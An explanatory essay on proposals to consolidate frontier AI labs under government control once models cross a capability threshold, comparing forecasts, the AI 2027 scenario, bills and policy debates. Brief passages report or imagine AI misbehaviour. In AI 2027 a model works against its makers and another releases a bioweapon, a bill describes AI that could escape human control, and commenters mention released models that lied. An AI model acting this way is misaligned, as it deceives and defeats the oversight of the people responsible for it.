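# Letting AI labs compete until a danger threshold, then consolidating them under government control

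## What would it mean to consolidate AI labs at a capability threshold?

Under a plan to consolidate AI labs at a capability threshold, private companies keep competing to build advanced AI until their models reach a level of ability that officials have set in advance. The government then puts the leading companies' work under one direction by merging the companies, commanding them or taking them over. Some writers recommend this, but many others only predict it, usually because they doubt that any government would leave a technology with serious military uses in private hands for long.

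For years the subject came up mainly among AI safety researchers and in classified policy discussions. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that it became public in early 2026, when the US Department of War fell out with the AI company Anthropic over military use of its models. The department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense.

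### The companies and what they own

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. In early 2026, jhallard, who had done technical work at one of these labs for a few years, listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and maybe Elon Musk's xAI in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. By late 2026, Meta belongs on the list too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. The blogger Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra trailed Fable by only three points on that index and matched it on another.

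China has a handful of labs in the next group, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Zhipu AI and Alibaba. Estimates of how far behind they are depend on the measure. Tom's Hardware puts the lag at six to nine months. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence for a much smaller gap on the LiveBench test, where DeepSeek's best score in September was 81.1 against Anthropic's 83.4. The larger estimate is probably more accurate, though Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. A two-point gap can hide a larger difference in ability when the leaders already score above 80, and the newest American models came out after the LiveBench comparison. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* also finds Chinese models months behind on general capability measures, and notes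 that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025.

Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 new research start-ups in two years, which have raised $23 billion between them and have few products. None of them appears in the standings above, but a plan that listed today's leaders by name would miss any that caught up. For now, an American consolidation would join roughly three to five companies, and the Chinese labs would continue outside it.

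If a government took over an AI lab, the most portable asset it would get is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, so weights are easy to seize or steal. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic has warned investors that foreign states or its own insiders might steal its models and other intellectual property. Weights also become outdated. In jhallard's scenario, a model that the government obtains by pressuring a lab is behind the best closed models within a quarter.

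Compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres on which models train and run, costs far more, and labs often don't own it. Anthropic largely rents. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that before its share sale the company disclosed $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due to be spent through 2030. The New York Times reached a lower figure, up to $807 billion, and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) adds that some of those agreements remain conditional. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists at least $110 billion for Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company and a competitor, over terms that run into 2029. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts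 Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also relies on Microsoft, Google and Broadcom for infrastructure and on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for chips. A government that seized Anthropic would therefore acquire leases and purchase commitments for most of its compute, not the hardware itself. Google, by contrast, is one of the companies that rent out compute.

A government consolidating the labs would also need their staff's knowledge, which it can't confiscate by order. According to jhallard, no lab has a reliable recipe for a better model. Researchers bet on the settings of a training run and get results they can't explain, and the judgement of a few specialists can separate a leading lab from a middling one. Californian employers can't hold staff to non-compete agreements, so those specialists are free to leave for a rival. jhallard's example was Meta, which offered researchers pay packages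 in the tens of millions of dollars and had still not rejoined the leaders in early 2026. Its position later that year suggests that money does buy some of this knowledge, with a delay. Automation may also make labs less dependent on these specialists, and so easier to command. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026.

Customers are an asset too, because their use of a model produces both revenue and training data for the next one.

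Buying a lab's shares would not necessarily give the government control of it. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust of outsiders with no financial stake in the company elects the majority of the board, and a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. On those matters, the founders could still outvote a government that had bought every share on the stock exchange.

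### Four things every plan has to settle

The *open period* is the time before the threshold, when companies compete. A plan has to specify what the government leaves alone during this period. The *capability threshold* is the level of ability, measured or judged, at which the government is supposed to act. The *trigger* is the event or finding that starts the action, together with the person or body entitled to declare it. The *response* is what the government then does.

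Even while labs are free to compete, the government has to make sure someone is checking whether a model has crossed the threshold. In the United States, much of this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with the labs. An executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing but invited labs to give the government access to new models during a 30-day window before release.

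The capability threshold could be a test score, the length of task a model can finish alone, or a particular dangerous skill. The Cairo Review's candidates include finding unknown software flaws at scale and lowering the barriers to biological engineering. A company's conduct might also be evidence that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected partners, which the Cairo Review interprets as a concession that some abilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

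The trigger is the least settled part of American practice. After a reported security flaw led the government to restrict access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for a time in 2026, nobody could say which office had the authority to decide. Cloud companies, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised. A precise threshold is of little use in that situation, because a score of 80% has no consequence until someone has the authority to announce it. The government also doesn't have to wait for a score. According to the Cairo Review, pressure for control is also to be expected if officials learn too late about a major training run, if the armed forces come to depend on a model, or if China makes a breakthrough.

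### The possible responses, from weakest to strongest

The table lists eight actions in rough order of force. Several of them, the first two especially, can also operate during the open period.

| Action | What it looks like | Does it merge rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | A lab notifies the government before a training run above a set size, as a 2023 executive order required until its repeal in January 2025. | No |
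| Pre-release testing | Government testers try to make a new model write cyberattacks while the public is still waiting for it. | No |
| Priority orders | The lab fills a military order for computing time first and makes its commercial customers wait. | No |
| Allocation of compute | Officials tell a cloud company to move 100,000 chips from one lab's account to another's. | Only if one project gets nearly everything |
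| Custody of weights | The newest model runs only in a guarded facility, and its own developers need an official's permission to copy it. | No |
| Ordered joint venture | Three labs must put their best researchers and newest models into one new organisation. | Yes |
| Temporary government operation | A manager whom the government appoints runs the lab for a year while the shareholders keep their shares. | Only if one manager runs several labs |
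| Ownership | The Treasury buys the company, and the government chooses its board. | Only if the state then combines what it has bought |

A government can take control of AI labs without merging them. Of the actions described here, only the joint venture necessarily combines competitors. A state could own three labs outright and let them keep racing each other, or end the race without owning any of them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, writes that if the president steered scarce computing resources to a government project, frontier training elsewhere might become impossible. The effect would resemble nationalization, though every company would still be in private hands. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas.) She adds that experts disagree about whether a president could do this in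 practice, particularly without Congress or the courts. By jhallard's estimate, officials could reassign existing data centres within weeks if the receiving lab were able to use them, while new chip orders would take months or years to play out.

Consolidation means bringing the staff, compute or models of several labs under one management, whoever owns them. Nationalization means that the state takes ownership of a company or its assets. Soft nationalization means that the state controls a lab's decisions through contracts, rules, access or shareholdings without fully owning the lab.

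Consolidation doesn't even require a national government. One of the futures that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly described to his staff has the main labs merge or pool their research in an international consortium, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. (He preferred an international inspectorate.)

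Other writers define "soft" nationalization differently. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* limits the term to equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships. It opposes these as well as outright ownership, because it holds that both treat AI as too important for competitive markets. Equity is hard to place on a scale of government control, since a government that owns a tenth of a lab's shares may control less than one that holds the lab's model weights. The Cairo Review uses the term broadly and judges that soft nationalization is already under way in the United States, while formal seizure remains an option for a crisis. The term seems too strong for reporting and voluntary tests, since drug companies also submit their products to regulators and aren't usually called nationalized. It fits better once officials can overrule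 a lab's decisions about what to train or release.

China would begin this process with more state control over its labs. Beijing already shapes them through model registration, procurement, compute allocation and party channels, which the Cairo Review calls "state steering". It can get much of what ownership would bring this way, and an outright takeover might drive away the engineers who make the labs useful. Outside observers might therefore be unable to identify a single moment when China consolidated its labs.

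### An illustration

This example is invented, including its law and numbers. A lab called Tern has 2,000 employees, rents its chips from two cloud companies and competes with two American rivals of similar size. Congress has set a capability threshold, which a model crosses if it can complete, without help, half of a set of research tasks that would each take a skilled engineer a month. The Secretary of Commerce may declare the threshold crossed, on CAISI's advice.

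At first Tern behaves like any other company. It reports its large training runs, shows new models to CAISI, cuts its prices and poaches staff. In March its best model completes 41% of the tasks. In June Tern tests the successor and gets 47%, but CAISI gets 55% by giving the same model more computing time per task. Tern objects that no customer would pay for that much computing. The Secretary hears both sides for nine days and declares that the threshold has been crossed.

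That afternoon the government issues a priority order that gives the security agencies first claim on Tern's computing capacity. Within a week the new model's weights are held in one guarded data centre, where Tern's engineers can work on them but need an official's approval for every copy. The two rivals have lost nothing so far, but their models are at 44% and 38%, and at their present pace both will cross the threshold before the end of the year. So in July officials forbid the cloud companies to start any large training run outside a joint project. In practice this merges the three labs' frontier work before a legal merger has been drafted. The formal joint venture follows in September, with 600 researchers, three sets of weights and a director appointed by the president.

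Tern still exists. Its shareholders hold the same shares, and customers still use its older model. It also still owes rent on chips that the project now uses, unless the government has agreed to pay. Forty of its researchers have refused security clearances and left. The government has consolidated frontier AI development in the United States without nationalizing any of the labs. If officials had stopped after putting Tern's weights under guard, they would have soft-nationalized one company while two others kept racing towards the same threshold.

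## Who has proposed or predicted this, and what do their plans say?

Few people have published a plan as complete as the invented one for Tern, in which Congress picks a test score and names the official who may declare that a model has reached it. The best-known accounts of an American AI merger are a forecast and a piece of fiction, and the relevant bills in Congress would only have officials draw up options. Each text can still be broken into an open period, a threshold, a trigger and a response, though the same parts tend to be missing.

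### One national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people, made the idea widely known with the forecast in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay he released in June 2024. He argued that AGI was only a few years away. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits the essay with moving talk of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) from Silicon Valley into the mainstream. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the case for AGI being so close rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

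In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be a weapon before it is a product, and he doesn't believe any state would leave its most important weapon with a start-up. He argues that a private lab couldn't protect its model weights from Chinese intelligence, and that its chief executive would hold power that democracies reserve for governments.

Aschenbrenner expected the labs to keep competing while Washington slowly caught on, and he gave rough milestones. Around 2025 or 2026, AI would beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving and bring the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents would be automating software engineering and other office work. His threshold for government action is a consensus among leading scientists, executives and officials that AGI is close, rather than any of these milestones. Frightening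 demonstrations would help build that consensus, such as a model that helps a novice make a bioweapon or hacks critical systems by itself. He also thought it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs would be a major part of the final trigger.

He doesn't say who would declare that the consensus had arrived. Congress would have to appropriate trillions of dollars, and he suggests in a footnote that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, but both steps come after someone has decided to act. A forecaster can leave out who decides, because opinion in Washington does shift without a formal finding, but a government using the forecast as a plan would have to specify it.

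Aschenbrenner expects the labs to "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his) into a joint venture with the big cloud companies and the government, perhaps through defence contracts. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and the venture would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster at record speed. He says this needn't be literal nationalization, though it might be, and compares the labs' future position to that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He expects the companies to return to selling civilian products once the dangerous period has passed, as Boeing did when it used its experience building bombers to make the 707.

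His evidence is mostly historical. In early 2020 American officials played down Covid, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The government moved more slowly on the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, it set up a committee on uranium, which made the physicist Enrico Fermi wait months for $6,000. British officials concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored their report for months. The full-scale project began that December.

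The government eventually acted in both cases, so they can't show how often it does. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* gives a longer list of technologies that never had a Manhattan Project: electricity, explosives, steel, computing and the internet. Armies depend on all of them, but private companies supply most of them, and the government remains a customer, often not the largest one. On this view, large-scale nationalization is expensive, and the state doesn't need it to protect secrets or stay ahead.

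This is a good objection to state ownership. It is weaker against the joint venture that Aschenbrenner thinks more likely, since the labs would then be suppliers to the government, as Boeing and Lockheed are. The main disagreement is over whether AI is more like the atomic bomb or the power grid. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months in AI could decide a war, which a similar lead in steel would be unlikely to do.

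Aschenbrenner is the best-known source for the idea that the state will take charge once AI becomes dangerous enough, but he doesn't recommend waiting for that point. He describes his main claim as a prediction, though he also calls a government project the only sane option. He expects the government to step in late but would like it to start early, because by the last moment the secrets and weights will already have been stolen.

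He predicts the project will get under way between late 2026 and 2028. In June 2026 The Cairo Review judged that the United States was not close to formal nationalization. That doesn't refute his prediction, because it never required formal nationalization and the period it covers had not yet begun.

The 2024 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urges a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse. The program would begin without waiting for a capability threshold or a period of open competition. The recommendation doesn't necessarily involve consolidation either, because a government programme could pursue AGI alongside the private labs without absorbing them.

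*America's Superintelligence Project* cites the commission's proposal as part of a growing demand for government involvement. It is the result of a year's work on how to set up and secure a national project, and it claims that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated all the frontier labs. Hastings-Woodhouse has also designed safeguards for a central project, but takes no position on whether there should be one.

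### A merger in fiction

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a merger in much more detail. The leading American lab is the fictional OpenBrain, and its main Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is about two months behind. For most of 2027 the American labs compete while the government focuses on keeping OpenBrain ahead of China. It tightens chip export controls and catches the last Chinese spy by wiretapping OpenBrain's employees.

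In the scenario AI 2027, the White House writes a contingency plan in August. If America's lead were in danger, officials could use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%.

Nobody uses the plan until November. Meanwhile, a whistleblower reveals evidence that OpenBrain's newest model is working against its makers. The government joins the company's managers on an oversight committee, which votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain replaces the suspect model with a safer one that speeds up AI research 20-fold instead of 70-fold, and DeepCent catches up.

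So the president bargains with OpenBrain's American rivals, which distrust OpenBrain's safety record and want to keep some of their power. They agree to a form of soft nationalization in return for concessions that include a place in the project. The president then uses the Act to shut down the AGI work of the top five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. Five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, now have to approve any change to the rules the AI follows. China's leaders fear that the American lead will become insurmountable. They want both countries to slow down, and they consider war if they can't get that.

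In this scenario, the merger is triggered by a shrinking lead over China, which the slowdown itself caused, rather than by an AI reaching a certain level of ability. According to the scenario's table of milestones, an AI can already do all the intellectual work of the best human AI researcher in August 2027, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies, yet that month the government only writes its contingency plan. A government that followed this example would need good intelligence about DeepCent more than a test of OpenBrain's models.

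Kokotajlo and his co-authors warn in AI 2027, beside the point where the story branches, that they don't recommend the slowdown ending as a roadmap. They do prefer it to the other ending, in which OpenBrain races on and the AI releases a bioweapon that kills everyone. They wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would be most likely to leave humans in control from the same starting point. The merger comes from the slowdown ending, so it is weak evidence of what they expected to happen.

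### Control in stages

Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, doubted that the government would run a single consolidated project. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), it predicted that officials would use one policy measure after another as their national-security worries grew, and would fully nationalize the companies only as a last resort. This scenario has no threshold at which competition ends. The companies stay private while their obligations grow, and at some point it becomes difficult to say whether the government is regulating them or running them.

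By June 2026 the government had taken some early steps, and The Cairo Review described the process in three stages. The first is visibility, in which labs report on their training runs, computing clusters and accidents, and officials test their models. Part of this already happens through CAISI. The second is conditional permission, in which the government gets access to training runs, restricts some releases and has a say over dangerous capabilities in hacking or biology. The third is operational integration, in which labs develop classified models in secure facilities, depend on defence contracts, and let officials direct some of their capacity in return for priority access to chips and power. Hard nationalization becomes a serious option only if these stages disappoint the government, or after a crisis.

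The Cairo Review lists four kinds of event that could push Washington towards operational integration or beyond. One is a model crossing a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its developer admits that a general release would be unsafe. The others are the late discovery of a training run, military dependence on a model, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

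Only that threshold concerns what a model can do, and the article doesn't specify a score for it or whose recognition would count. A plan built around a capability threshold would therefore cover only one of the four routes to greater state control that the Cairo Review article predicts. Even if the test were carefully chosen, a military emergency could lead the state to take control before any model met it.

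According to the article, the most likely American outcome is a group of privately owned labs that resembles the defence industry, with security clearances, mandatory reports and government priority in a crisis. A direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and antitrust that nobody could settle quickly. The article warns against waiting for a crisis, which it describes as the characteristic American danger, because private labs might keep their autonomy until an emergency forced officials to intervene hurriedly on improvised legal grounds.

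The Cairo Review predicts that China will take harder measures if an indispensable lab resists the state's guidance, if a model causes a serious security or political incident, or if war or a crisis over Taiwan threatens the country's access to chips. China might also do so if the state lost control over compute, for example because labs trained on foreign clusters, or if there were evidence that American or allied labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms whose goals differed from the state's.

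That last condition mirrors Washington's fear of a Chinese breakthrough, so if either country announced that it had crossed its own threshold, the other might respond by consolidating its labs. Even then, Beijing would probably tighten its existing controls first and seize a company only if those failed.

The government could also gain control of a lab without any threshold. In a thought experiment by jhallard, a contract dispute ends with the government obtaining an existing model on its own terms. It then asks for the newest model and compels the lab to retrain it to stop refusing military tasks. Important researchers leave and investors get scared. The government can't let the lab fail, because so much of the economy has invested in it, so it guarantees the lab's debts and demands seats on the board. Each step leads to the next, until the government has partial control of one lab while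 the lab's rivals keep competing. At no point do officials decide that AI has become too dangerous for private companies to control.

### The nationalization clause in Congress

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. The programme's duties would include developing options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage the development of artificial superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise".

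This bill would let companies keep competing, but under supervision. Any developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part in the testing programme and, on request, hand over its code, training data and model weights. It couldn't deploy the system without complying, and breaking these rules would cost at least $1 million a day.

The bill sets a separate, non-numerical threshold for drastic options, which is superintelligence. It defines this as AI that can pursue broad goals autonomously for long stretches in open-ended settings, matches or exceeds people across most domains, and might be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A system also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to have all of these characteristics.

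The wording doesn't make clear whether officials should prepare options immediately or only once superintelligence becomes likely. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* interprets it as a duty that begins when tests suggest that superintelligence is coming. Either way, some preparation would happen early, because the energy secretary would have to give Congress a recommendation for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The recommendation would include options for dealing with any imminent dangers that testing had revealed.

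The senators' bill asks for a contingency plan. It would not make anyone responsible for determining that superintelligence seems likely; the secretary would run the tests and make recommendations to Congress. The bill also would not give anyone the power to nationalize a lab, so a takeover would need some other legal authority or another act of Congress.

Biometric Update considered this perhaps the most controversial clause in the bill, and reported that its sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, regard thinking about extreme scenarios as a strength. In its commentary *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, welcomed the clause as a sign that the sponsors took the subject seriously.

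The Cairo Review attributes the same phrase to a later draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, but the phrase first appeared in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Blackburn's draft probably copies the provision, because it includes an Energy Department programme with the same name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) also reports that the draft directs the department to study nationalizing AI labs. Her office's summary, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentions the testing programme but not nationalization.

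Neither text has advanced far. The Senate referred the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026.

Blackburn's draft is at an earlier stage. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) describes a nearly 300-page discussion draft covering AI and the internet, and her office still called it a discussion draft in a 22 April press release, *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list the law firm updated on 3 August, includes only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025.

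The Foundation for American Innovation opposes the testing programme as well as the study of nationalization. It sees no reason to duplicate CAISI, and it argues that sending model weights to the Energy Department would give spies another place to steal them from. The department suffered 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into its business networks in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons.

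These examples count against Aschenbrenner's case for a government project, which depends heavily on the state keeping secrets better than companies do. He could reply that he wants the intelligence agencies to guard the weights at a purpose-built site, not to send copies to a civilian department. But the plant is part of the nuclear weapons complex, so the government doesn't always keep intruders out of its most sensitive work either.

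### Demands for state ownership in 2026

Some politicians and commentators called for state ownership of AI in 2026, mostly without waiting for a danger threshold. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports that Italy's Five Star Movement put "state-run" AI into its programme to protect public institutions from the power of large technology companies. In Corriere della Sera, the columnist Beppe Severgnini argued that nationalizing AI was possible and necessary.

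Il Foglio objects that the party confuses state intervention in AI with technological sovereignty, meaning Italian control over data and security, which private Italian or European companies could also provide. A more basic problem is that none of the frontier labs is Italian, so the Italian government could build or buy its own model but couldn't take over the companies whose power worries the party.

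In early June, President Trump raised the possibility of public equity stakes in the leading labs, according to the Cairo Review, which cites the government's existing stake in the chipmaker Intel as a precedent. Such stakes wouldn't by themselves consolidate the labs.

The heads of the labs have asked for a stronger state without asking for an owner. Il Foglio notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both want the federal government to oversee the most powerful companies, and that neither mentions nationalization. (Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, suspects them of self-interest.)

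### What the plans leave blank

| Text | Open period | Measure | Decider | Response | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Labs race while Washington catches on | Consensus that AGI is close | None named | Labs merge into a joint venture with the government | Predicts it, and would prefer it early |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | Labs race while the government backs the leader | Shrinking lead over China | The president, after bargaining with the labs | Rivals' compute goes to the leader | Imagines it without recommending it |
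| Convergence Analysis | Private labs under growing obligations | National-security concern | None named | More levers, with ownership as a last resort | Predicts control, doubts a single project |
| US-China Commission | None | None | None named | A crash programme to acquire AGI | Recommends starting now |
| The Cairo Review | Voluntary testing and some reporting | A recognized dangerous ability, or one of three other shocks | Unsettled | Deeper control, with seizure only in a crisis | Predicts it |
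| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Competition with compulsory testing above 10^26 operations | Superintelligence "seems likely to arise" | None named; the energy secretary runs the tests | Options for Congress | Prepares for it |
| Blackburn's draft | A testing programme with the same name | None in her office's summary | None in her office's summary | A study of nationalization, by the Foundation for American Innovation's account | Prepares for it |

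The commission's proposal is the only outright recommendation in the table, and it involves no waiting. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's threshold of 10^26 operations is the only number that would have legal force, and it would determine which companies must submit to testing. It measures the computing used to train a model, so a lab that trained more efficiently could build a more capable model and stay below it. The percentages in AI 2027 describe who has the chips before and after the merger, and would not help decide when to order one.

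Plans just as rarely name who would decide. In AI 2027's scenario the president does, but the rival companies have already consented, so nobody challenges the decision. A president who ordered three unwilling labs to consolidate would have to show which finding justified the order and who was entitled to make that finding.

A minor provision of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest to a procedure for setting the threshold. It lets the energy secretary propose a new definition of the systems that the testing programme covers, but the definition takes effect only after Congress approves it in a joint resolution. The bill has no such arrangement for nationalization, but a law on consolidation could set its threshold in the same way. Officials would propose a test and a score, and Congress would vote on both before any model had reached that score.

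## Why wait for a threshold instead of consolidating now or never?

If Congress voted on a test and a score in advance, it would be betting that the right time to merge the labs is still to come. None of the well-known plans defends that bet at length. The most useful arguments about timing come from a debate over the simpler question of whether one AI project is better than several.

### The argument for waiting

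While models are weak, a bad one does limited damage, so a country can let several companies experiment. Their competition speeds up progress and brings products to more people. They also approach safety in different ways, and none of them has sole control of anything that could threaten everyone else. A government that merged them at this stage would give up these benefits for little gain.

The gains from merging the labs grow as models improve. Companies in a race may skimp on testing, which matters more when a model can attack a power grid than when it can only write a bad essay. Stolen weights can also be used as a weapon once models are capable enough. The ability to halt development with one decision becomes more valuable too, because rival chief executives each have a reason to wait for someone else to stop first. If these gains rise faster with capability than the benefits of competition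 do, the best time to switch is when the two are equal.

A little notation makes the assumptions clearer. Let m(c) be the value of having many projects while AI passes through capability level c, o(c) the value of having one, and K(c) the cost of merging the labs at that level. The best level s at which to switch satisfies

o(s) − m(s) = −K′(s),

where K′ is the rate at which merging becomes more expensive as capability rises. If the cost never changes, K′ is zero, and the government should switch as soon as one project is as good as many. If the cost rises, the government should move earlier, while one project is still slightly worse. "Now" is the right answer if that point has already passed. "Never" is right if one project always stays worse, perhaps because its dangers grow as quickly as its advantages. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the argument rests on judgements about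 which way they move.

### Does competition help while models are weak?

The most detailed comparison is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought calls development "centralized" if only one project does pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. Its best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good, but it thinks nobody should be confident either way.

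Forethought thinks competition can improve safety as well as undermine it, because rivals have a reason to look for flaws in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. In a comment on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one of its authors argued that a single good lab could change how all the others behave. It might find a reliable way to make AI systems do what people intend, or show by experiment that ordinary training produces systems that seek power. It might also prove that careful development is worthwhile, which would leave the other labs with no excuse for not doing the same.

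The author thought this effect outweighed the danger of a single bad lab at current capability levels and for the next few years, but that the balance could easily reverse once superhuman AI could design world-ending weapons. This is very close to the argument for waiting, although the author offered it as a personal judgement and didn't propose a merger.

The commenter on the other side compared building AGI to drawing from an urn in which some balls are disastrous. If each project has a 5% chance of producing a dangerously misaligned system, five projects have about a 23% chance of producing at least one. A safe system doesn't cancel out a dangerous one if attacking people is easier than defending them.

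That calculation treats the labs' failures as independent. Labs that hire from the same pool and train models in similar ways will probably make similar mistakes, so adding more labs is less dangerous than the calculation implies. But their safety research will also be less varied. Anyone who values competition for its variety therefore has to accept some of the added risk of having more labs.

Several months later the same commenter had become more pessimistic, because companies had released models that blatantly lied and customers, including the commenter, had switched to them anyway for their greater capability. The Forethought author agreed that this was some evidence against relying on customers, and had also become more worried about racing. The author still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six. The United States has three to five frontier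 labs, so on that view merging some of them might be better than either keeping them all separate or creating a single national project.

Commenters also disagreed about fusion power. Researchers tried many reactor designs in the 1960s, but for about half a century most government funding then went to one of them, the tokamak. One commenter blamed this centralization for slow progress, and another estimated from Wikipedia that about half of today's fusion companies use other designs from the 1960s. A third replied that fusion was waiting for better magnets and electronics, and that the field may have centralized because the problem was hard. Even if that is right, a national AI project could put its whole budget into one approach and never find out whether the others would have worked.

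Competition also has to keep power in check, which it can do only while the labs have similar capabilities. Fist and Khan point out in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If AI begins to automate AI research, the same delay could leave the public much further behind, and one company might gain a large advantage in hacking or persuasion. Competition could then stop restraining the leading lab before the government had consolidated the labs. This is a reason to base the threshold on automated AI research, even if some other ability looks more frightening.

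### What changes if the merger comes late

Forethought compares one project with several and says less about when to switch, but timing affects most of its arguments.

A late merger would do nothing about the early years of the domestic race. But Forethought thinks the crucial time to slow down is between human-level and superintelligent AI, so a late merger could still keep much of the benefit of an early one. Forethought also expects that regulation could calm a race between American labs. If the government waited a few years, officials would know whether regulation had worked and whether a merger was necessary.

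Pooling the labs' chips, however, would speed up development. If three labs of equal size merged, the new project would have three times as much compute as any of them had, just after officials had declared their models dangerous. Forethought sees a possible advantage, since a larger lead over China would give the United States more time to pause later, but it also suspects that a project created to beat China would be politically hard to stop. So a plan that relies on the merger for safety needs a separate decision to slow down.

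China's response is another difficulty. One commenter on *Should there be just one western AGI project?* argued that Forethought should compare one project with several at the same level of capability instead of on the same date. The model would then be equally worth stealing, the commenter reasoned, and a single project would guard it better. This comparison suits a threshold plan, which takes effect at a level of capability. An author replied that China would also react to the merger itself. If the US government pooled everything to build AGI quickly, China would race harder and try harder to steal the weights than if private companies had reached the same level. An official finding that a model had crossed a danger threshold would probably make that reaction stronger.

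In the same debate, a security calculation with openly invented numbers gave a thief a 50% chance of breaking into one national project. If the thief has to divide the effort among three labs and has only a 33% chance at each, the chance of at least one success is still 70%. Forethought replies that a national project might be much bigger than the labs it replaced. Three labs with 100 employees each have 300 people who could leak something, while a crash programme might have 1,000. One author also expected that the government could protect two to five projects against routine operations by the most capable states, and maybe against their highest-priority operations.

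Aschenbrenner worried that a late project would begin after the labs' secrets had been stolen. Another commenter thought early theft less serious, because a model that isn't directly dangerous and can't automate research is of little use to a thief. The author who replied was not confident that strong security would be ready before models became dangerous. I would give that concern more weight than the commenter's reassurance, because a lab can't recover stolen weights. But it supports guarding the labs early, which the government can do without merging them.

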